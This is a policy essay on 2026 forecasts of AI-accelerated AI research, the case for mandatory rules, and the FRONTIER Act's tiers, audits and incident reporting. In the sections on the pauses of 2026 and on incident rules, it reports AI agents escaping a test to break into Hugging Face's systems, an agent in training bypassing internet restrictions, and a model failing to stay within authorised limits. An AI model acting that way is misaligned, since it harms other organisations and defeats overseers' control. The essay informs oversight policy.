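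METR's November report changed these forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

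They infer from METR's estimates that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model assigned less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

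This procedure is reasonable if the model is sound and METR's number is right. But when an observation has less than a 4 percent chance under a model, the model or the observation may well be wrong, and keeping only the few runs that match doesn't correct the error. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the error highly preliminary, and their own forecasts are later than February.

Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They extend recent trends in AI's skill at choosing what to research, in the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads, and in staff members' estimates of their own productivity. The methods mostly reuse data from Anthropic, including the staff estimates that METR considers very weak evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for these dates than it appears.

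The forecasters also ran the model assuming that AI's contribution was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. At that rate the speed-up doubles in about a year, as in the 2.5-year case of the eight-year example. Yet adding the May figure made the forecast later, because the speed-up was growing even faster in most of the runs that reached 1.7 by November. Two uncertain figures cannot establish a growth rate. METR would not have been surprised if total progress in the autumn had been only 1.3 times as fast as before, in which case there might be hardly any growth to extrapolate.

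Others read the same report more cautiously. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about extreme risks still expect them in a few years, not a few months. The article also quotes a sceptic who says METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

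### Forecasts of other milestones

In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated about a 30 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. This milestone, fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, is stricter than automating months-long projects.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050 for the experts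 and 2047 for the strong forecasters. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecasts in late July were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The forecast date therefore differs by about four years depending on which definition is used.

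| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, by tentative extrapolation |
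| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Someone who accepts both Clark's odds and the expert panel's date must believe that automated AI research would take about two decades to produce systems that outperform good lawyers and managers. People who expect an intelligence explosion think this would happen quickly.

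### Has AI caused the faster progress?

The long-running trends mostly show that progress is fast, not that AI is accelerating it. A horizon can keep doubling every three months without any feedback loop. The doubling time did shorten from seven months to three, but that change, like the jump in Epoch's index, began in 2024, too early for AI's own research to explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well steady and accelerating curves predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

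When Claude Mythos Preview beat the trend in the spring, there were again ordinary explanations. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals or trained an unusually large model (Mythos cost about five times as much). He doubted that AI had sped up researchers enough to explain the jump. METR's later findings on unreleased models and training compute weaken both ordinary explanations.

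METR's judgement that AI now causes most of the acceleration is therefore the best evidence for a feedback loop, but it covers only one company for about a year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In the first case, part of the measured acceleration is an error.

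In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to the forecasts on different grounds, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

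This is a serious problem for any forecast that treats benchmark tasks as if they were research projects, including the mid-2028 extrapolation. It is less of a problem for METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerned well-specified tasks. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released any in comparable detail. Such data would show whether AI's progress on real research has also sped up at Anthropic, the one company where METR found a doubling.

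## Does the prospect of faster AI research justify mandatory rules?

The prospect of faster AI research is a good reason to make developers disclose how they use AI to build AI, and to give the government the means to check those disclosures. It is a weaker reason for detailed safety standards, because nobody yet knows which standards would work, and an even weaker reason for a general halt. The case for rules against AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons does not depend on faster AI research.

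Lehane made the argument in a single sentence in September. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. AI may speed up AI research soon enough to matter for laws that Congress writes now.
2. Laws take longer to write and apply than new capabilities take to appear, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.
3. The acceleration happens through internal use, where outsiders cannot see it.
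4. Competition makes it costly for one company to hold back alone, so voluntary promises weaken when people most need them.
5. Binding rules would do better.

Someone who accepts the first four can still reject the last, since a problem that defeats voluntary promises may also defeat Congress.

### Soon enough to matter

A law that Congress passes in 2027 would probably stay in force for years, so the argument depends on a reasonable chance of a large acceleration in AI development during that time, not on AI taking over research next year. That chance is hard to dismiss because METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, even though forecasts of when more powerful systems will arrive range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

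The chance of disaster needed to justify a rule depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a reporting law costs developers $100 million a year and might help prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A halt to frontier training that cost $100 billion a year would have to prevent one such disaster every year, or something much worse. Evidence strong enough to justify the reporting law can therefore be far too weak to justify a halt.

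The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, came to a similar view when it examined the employees' letter on pacing automated AI research. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. It found much less understanding of how far automation would accelerate AI capabilities or how dangerous the result would be, but still thought some preparation was warranted.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known opponents of this premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that adopting earlier technologies such as electricity took decades. A hospital has to test a new system, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, however capable the system is. On this view, governments have time to respond by ordinary means and should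 make society more resilient before they restrict who can develop AI.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that faster AI research would transform the whole economy within a year or two. It is less reassuring about the developers, who can use their own systems without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to Claude in little more than a year. Slow adoption also doesn't protect outsiders, since OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without the company adopting them first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more relevant to rules for hospitals, banks and employers than to rules for frontier developers.

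### Waiting for proof

The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, shows how slowly even an ambitious law can take effect. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest current proposal, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. If AI development were moving twice as fast as before, developers would make what used to be three years of progress in that time. The drafters seem to have recognized this problem, because the bill's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

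Evidence about risk also arrives slowly. Anthropic (2026) described this difficulty in February, when it rewrote its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. If a government waits for this kind of proof, the evidence it gets will always be about an older model.

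Faster AI research could also spread the problem beyond AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI researchers would compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Legislatures would then face many new technologies at once. That prediction is much less certain than the observed delays in lawmaking.

The main objection to mandatory rules is that writing them before people understand a risk may lock in the wrong provisions. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. California's law is an example of what can go wrong, since its definition of loss of control requires that somebody be hurt.

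Anthropic's attempts to define dangerous automation of AI research are an even better example. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company added a threshold for such automation in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. It returned to a single threshold in February 2026, then revised it in April and July. The July version excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

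That makes five versions in 21 months. A company can rewrite its policy whenever its board agrees. If Congress had copied the March 2025 version into a statute, developers would now be complying with a definition that the company that wrote it dropped within a year.

The best reply is that Congress can legislate without settling the technical details. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed "radical optionality", in which governments would build the tools now that they might need in a later crisis (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 456*). For example, Congress could require developers to give CAISI access to models in internal use and let CAISI decide each year what to measure. If the acceleration never came, CAISI would have collected some unremarkable data at modest cost.

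But this flexibility gives officials more discretion. An agency that can change its tests quickly can also change them to favour a company, or to punish one that has annoyed the president. Congress could reduce that danger by making the agency publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court, although both steps would slow down changes to the tests and so make the approach less attractive.

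### What outsiders can't see

Developers have strong reasons to use their best models privately. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff. A model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Keeping it private also stops competitors from using it to catch up.

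They acknowledge having limited evidence that this already happens. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it public. Some of the delay was probably good for safety, since OpenAI used the early version of Voice Engine for safety research. The examples still show that a company can use a model internally for a long time before the public can examine it or a law that starts at release applies to it.

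The internal version may also be riskier than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, in their own research. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

Stix and colleagues studied more than 20 legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal use, because "deploy" need not mean "release to the public". Kwon and Casper examined four of the main laws and proposals more closely and found gaps. California and New York explicitly cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Both rely on quarterly summaries without specifying which changes to a model require an earlier update. This matters because developers can modify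 an internal model continuously when no customers depend on a stable version. The summaries contain the company's conclusions about risk but not the underlying test data, and neither state has a way to verify them independently.

New York will require developers to register, so the state will know which companies to watch but not which models they are using. A regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists, and often only the company could tell it. Regulators in other industries avoid this problem by starting oversight earlier. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing.

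Outsiders already get some information through METR's work at Anthropic and CAISI's tests of unreleased models. In its policy, Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than those it has already analysed publicly. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies. This is more informative than state law requires. However, Anthropic decides when a model qualifies and what to redact, and its competitors have no obligation to provide such an analysis.

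A law requiring every developer to report how much of its research AI leads would solve that problem, but officials would still not know what share should worry them. If one developer reported 26 percent, they would not know whether to worry at that level or only at, say, 60 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this difficulty about automation metrics in general, and adds that such metrics don't show whether a company's staff still understand the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a set of these metrics but leaves whether and how to require human oversight to future work.

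AI models may become harder to understand, even for people with full access to them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is becoming harder to tell why models do what they do. This is a reason to start collecting data early. A regulator that starts after research has accelerated will have no earlier figures for comparison.

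The lack of outside visibility is the best-supported premise in the argument and the one that leads most directly to a law. Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information secret, so outsiders probably would not get it reliably unless the law required disclosure.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

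The company gave a competitive reason. Its policy now states that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found that no company could implement some safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

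Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, but only if the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and has not yet made a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, where Anthropic's policy is only that it would "strongly consider pausing". According to the argument for mandatory rules, this is the situation in which promises will fail.

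Williams and Freund argue that the change is smaller than it first appears. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and Williams and Freund had already thought the company unlikely to pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one that the company would not keep.

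That seems right, but it supports the case for regulation. Anthropic invented this kind of promise, then decided that it could not keep the most important part on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund argued that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for stronger rules, which it did in June with its legislative framework.

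### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

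OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

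Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could cite these decisions to support his view. Arab News' *Trump dismisses AI safety alarm* reports that he described pausing and pacing as "all voluntary things that they could do" if they felt their company was out of control. Competition clearly does not make restraint impossible, since OpenAI shelved a flagship model without any law forcing it to, even though doing so is expensive while competitors go on selling theirs.

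The pauses are weaker evidence about the restraint that faster research might require. Each followed an incident or a bad test result, so the company had an obvious problem to fix. The August pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. A developer worried about acceleration might have to slow down when nothing had gone wrong, and stay slow for a year or more while safety research caught up. By November, OpenAI was already citing the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

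Whether companies need a law to restrain themselves for that long depends on what each would do if the others stopped. If two developers would both rather slow down together than race, each needs only good evidence that the other has slowed down, and a voluntary agreement with reliable inspection might work. But if each would speed ahead once the other slowed down, inspection would reveal cheating without preventing it, so they would also need penalties. Amodei and Altman talk as if they were in the first position. A company that is behind, or one that thinks the danger is exaggerated, may well be in the second.

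### Does the government already have enough power?

President Trump thinks further restrictions on AI companies could hurt American competitiveness, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He said on 14 September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. He did not list these powers, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) found it unclear which rules he meant. Several federal powers apply to AI developers, but they were mostly designed for other problems.

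| Authority | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | People who intentionally break into computers, with or without AI | Break-ins by an agent that nobody intended |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims about a product's safety | Dangers that neither mislead nor injure consumers |
| Defense Production Act | Information from companies about industries that matter to national defence, and priority for government orders | Any standard of safety for AI models |
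| Export controls | Transfers of chips and other sensitive technology to foreigners | Most research inside an American company |
| Military procurement | Companies that want defence contracts | Companies that can do without them |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to covering internal use. President Biden invoked it in a 2023 executive order that told the Commerce Department to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations, including their safety tests and how they protected the model. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. A president can therefore require some of the missing information without a new law, but the next president can drop the requirement.

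Trump also said that his administration had already used its powers on Anthropic. He didn't elaborate, but in one well-known case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blocked the company from certain military contracts because it would not let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, Arab News reports. This shows that the government has leverage over a developer. But Hegseth used it against a company that was insisting on limits, so it is no substitute for a safety rule.

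Existing law is strongest against people who deliberately misuse AI and companies that lie about their products. It offers the least protection when a company is honestly and legally automating its own research, which is where the argument from acceleration is strongest. The August framework for testing new models doesn't fill this gap, because it applies when a model is nearly ready for launch.

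### Would binding rules do better?

Unlike a company's promise, a law can compel access to information and impose the same duty on every developer, so that complying doesn't put a careful company at a disadvantage. Anthropic accepts much of this in its own policy, where it says that having third parties oversee all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry.

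But a weak law could change little. California's SB 53, though already in force, did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because the law lets each developer write its own safety plan. A federal law that copied this approach would make companies publish their promises without making them keep the most important ones.

Mowshowitz listed other ways a federal law could fail in his comments on OpenAI's June blueprint. Congress might start from state laws that were already compromises and weaken them further. Even billion-dollar fines might not be enough on their own. The government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it only against companies it disliked. People might also conclude that Congress had solved the problem, which would make a second law harder to pass.

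These failures are avoidable, but they mean that the case for binding rules holds only for rules with penalties large enough to influence developers and an agency able to impose them. The agency's capacity is the easiest of these conditions to check. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. If Congress gives CAISI new duties without the money to hire people who understand frontier models, developers will in practice continue to judge themselves.

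### Why not a halt?

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar think disclosure and audits would be too weak. According to MeriTalk, their planned bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. The argument for mandatory rules gives their view some support. If progress reached ten times today's pace, as Chan and colleagues think it could, an annual audit would describe models the company had replaced long ago, and a report might warn the government of a danger too late for it to act.

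This argument is hard to answer for anyone confident in the first two premises. The usual reply is that nobody should be that confident, since chips or data may run short. A general halt would also immediately give up the benefits of AI to avoid a danger that may be years away or may never come. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who says there should be "rules and guardrails" for AI, calls efforts to slow its development an "impossible endeavor". A halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

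In practice, a regulator also could not enforce a halt without most of the powers that Sanders and Casar consider insufficient. Their bill's summary, as WLRN quotes it, defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Some AI systems already exceed nearly everyone at mathematics but make mistakes that no competent office worker would, so officials would have to decide which abilities count. They would also have to test for those abilities and find out whether a company was training such a system in secret, which requires access to internal models.

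So even a halt would require inspection first, but inspection alone may not be enough. If research is speeding up fast, a government gains little from identifying a dangerous model it can't stop, which is why the stronger bills in Congress combine inspection with the power to stop a model.

### If the acceleration turns out to be modest

Even if AI never makes research more than about twice as fast, much of the case for regulation would still hold, because today's models are already capable enough to cause concern.

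Hacking is the clearest example of a risk that doesn't depend on faster AI research. In early 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. He pointed to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which an allegedly Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code. Biological risk doesn't depend on acceleration either, since Anthropic can no longer use quick tests to argue strongly that its models pose little of this risk.

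| Possible rule | Would a modest acceleration still justify it? |
|---|---|
| Tests for help with hacking and biological weapons | Yes, because of what current models can do |
| Reports of serious incidents, including those during testing | Yes, because agents have already broken into other companies' systems |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Yes, because a thief could remove the safeguards |
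| Reports on how much AI research AI does | Probably, because they are cheap and would show whether the speed-up was growing |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Partly, for a model that was about to help cause a disaster |
| Limits on the pace of progress or on automated research | Hardly, because their main purpose is to prevent a runaway acceleration |

Some oversight of internal use would also be justified even if AI research stopped accelerating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer was involved, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered them. IFP's recommendations for Congress fit this uncertainty fairly well because they include disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would be useful whether or not the acceleration continues.

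However, Congress would have less reason to hurry if the acceleration were modest. It could watch how New York's law works in 2027 and what the first Illinois audits find in 2028, then copy whatever proved useful. But if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, those audits will come after the systems they were meant to prepare for.

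## What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each model it releases and to tell the government about serious incidents. Larger developers would also have to follow a published safety plan and hire an auditor to check that they do. The largest would need a licensed outside assessor to judge whether the plan was good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covers models in internal use, but it does not treat fast AI research as a danger in itself.

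Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November but had not released its full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At that point, the July text was the only complete version.

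### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they grow:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months.
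- A *very large* frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

The dollar figures are three-year totals and include a company's affiliates, so a laboratory inside a big technology group would normally count the group's revenue as well as its own. Companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
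|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
| Frontier AI framework | Large and very large | Published, then reviewed at least once a year |
| Compliance audit | Large and very large | Every year |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large and very large | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
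| Registration with the Commerce Department | Large and very large | Every year |
| Assessment by a licensed organization | Very large | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

Suppose a company has had $2 billion in revenue over three years and spent $6 billion on AI. It meets both tests for the middle tier and neither for the top one. It would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit, but no licensed assessor would judge the plan. Even if it had spent $60 billion, it would be in the middle tier because its revenue would be below $5 billion.

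Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls this a loophole, because a company still at the research stage could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. The gap is wider than that, because a company with no revenue would also fall outside the middle tier. If it used its model only for its own AI research, it would not have to publish a framework, undergo an audit or send summaries, and it would not need a transparency report because it would never release the model. Its main remaining duty would be to report incidents. A secretive, well-funded laboratory that automates its research is close to the worst case in the argument from acceleration, yet the bill would require less of it than of a company selling a chatbot.

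King's remedy is to put a company in the top tier if it passes either test. Anthropic's June framework similarly covers developers with either high AI revenue or high AI spending.

He also criticises the compute threshold, which Commerce could raise but never lower. The bill requires officials to consider better algorithms when they set the threshold, yet better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimated, developers could match today's 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the computing power in about two and a half years. The leading developers would probably still be covered, since they keep training bigger models, but a follower with an equally dangerous model might not be. King suggests letting officials move the threshold both ways, or also covering models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

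### Reports and incidents

A transparency report describes a model's intended uses and restrictions, along with any assessment of catastrophic risk the developer made under its framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so its report might contain no risk assessment.

The rules on incidents are stronger than California's. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the term would very probably cover agents leaving a test and breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at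 Hugging Face.

In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited that break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would give only officials access to incident reports. Developers would file them confidentially, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them. Commerce would combine the incidents, without names, in a yearly summary for Congress and the president, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. The bill also omits a duty, which OpenAI proposed in September, to notify the organisation whose systems a model had breached.

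Breaking any of these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost up to $365 million, which is about 0.7 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year.

### Audits and assessments

Under the bill, an audit checks whether a company followed its safety plan, while an assessment judges whether the plan is adequate. Suppose a company plans to give each model a multiple-choice exam on biological weapons and release the model if it scores below 90 percent. The auditor would check whether the company gave the exam and respected the limit. The assessor would judge whether a multiple-choice exam is a good way to detect a model that could help someone build a weapon.

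Any competent third party could do the audit, provided neither it nor the developer had a financial interest in the other. The auditor would see unredacted records and could interview staff. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the result.

Only an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, could do the assessment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Unlike California, the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for every framework, so a middle-tier company couldn't satisfy its auditor with an empty plan.

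An IVO would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another week to judge that answer. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days. This would make the assessment better suited to fast-changing models than the yearly audit.

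The bill is weakest after a bad report, because no clause expressly obliges the company to make the fixes that the IVO recommends. The company has to describe its response and publish a redacted version of the report, and embarrassment may lead it to make the fixes. Commerce might be able to require them, because the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that instruction appears among the rules for IVOs and may apply only to them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for this gap to be closed, so that the government has ways to push companies to fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

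### The June draft had different rules

Many descriptions of the bill confuse it with an earlier one. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered research funding, schools and workforce programmes. They later split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft's safety provisions, but the sponsors changed them considerably.

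| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Tier above "large" | None | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Who audits | A licensed IVO, twice a year | Any competent third party, once a year |
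| Who assesses the plan | The same IVO, for every large developer | An IVO, for very large developers only |
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of CAISI | The new Under Secretary |

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the draft's revenue threshold, and IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column by a privacy professionals' association, reports the twice-yearly audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the draft gave IVOs both jobs. Under the draft, the company with $2 billion in revenue would probably have needed an IVO.

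The confusion continued at a panel on 1 December, where a Utah legislator criticised a three-year ban on state laws in the "Frontier AI Act", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The three-year limit is in the June draft. The July bill would override fewer state laws, but with no end date.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

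An IVO would have to decide whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits a year and thinks the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. If the accident has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $40 billion and the model passes. At 6 percent, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody knows how to tell a 4 percent chance from a 6 percent chance for an event that has never happened. Drug regulators also compare benefits with risks, but they can measure both in clinical trials.

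Even with better estimates, the test would have problems. It wouldn't require a $10 million safeguard that cut the chance from 4 percent to 1 percent, though that would be an obvious bargain, because the model already passes without it. The test also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. If the same model had benefits of $150 billion a year, it would pass even with a yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster just under 15 percent, which very few people would call acceptable. And the accident would also hurt people other than the customers who get most of the benefits.

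An IVO would not have to do this crude calculation. Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments and could convene expert panels on particular risks to advise it on licences. In practice, an IVO would probably look for specific safeguards, such as security that could stop a skilled thief, and infer from them that the risk was low. This method is more workable, but officials and approved assessors would then set much of the real standard. King considers this the bill's main strength, since a technical standard that Congress wrote today would soon be out of date. It also means that a lax Under Secretary could make the standard very weak without a change in the law.

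### An unreleased model that does AI research

Suppose a company in the top tier has a model that it has not released, and the model does most of the company's AI research. The company would owe no transparency report, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. Almost every other duty would apply:

- Its framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and its auditor would check that it followed those rules.
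- It would have to send Commerce regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.
- It would have to report incidents and indicate whether they involved internal use.
- Its IVO would have to assess the internal model as well as the released ones.
- The Secretary could suspend the internal use of the model, or its development.

The IVO is the biggest improvement on state law. Kwon and Casper found that California and New York cannot independently verify what companies tell them about internal use. An IVO could examine a company's records and systems and question its staff.

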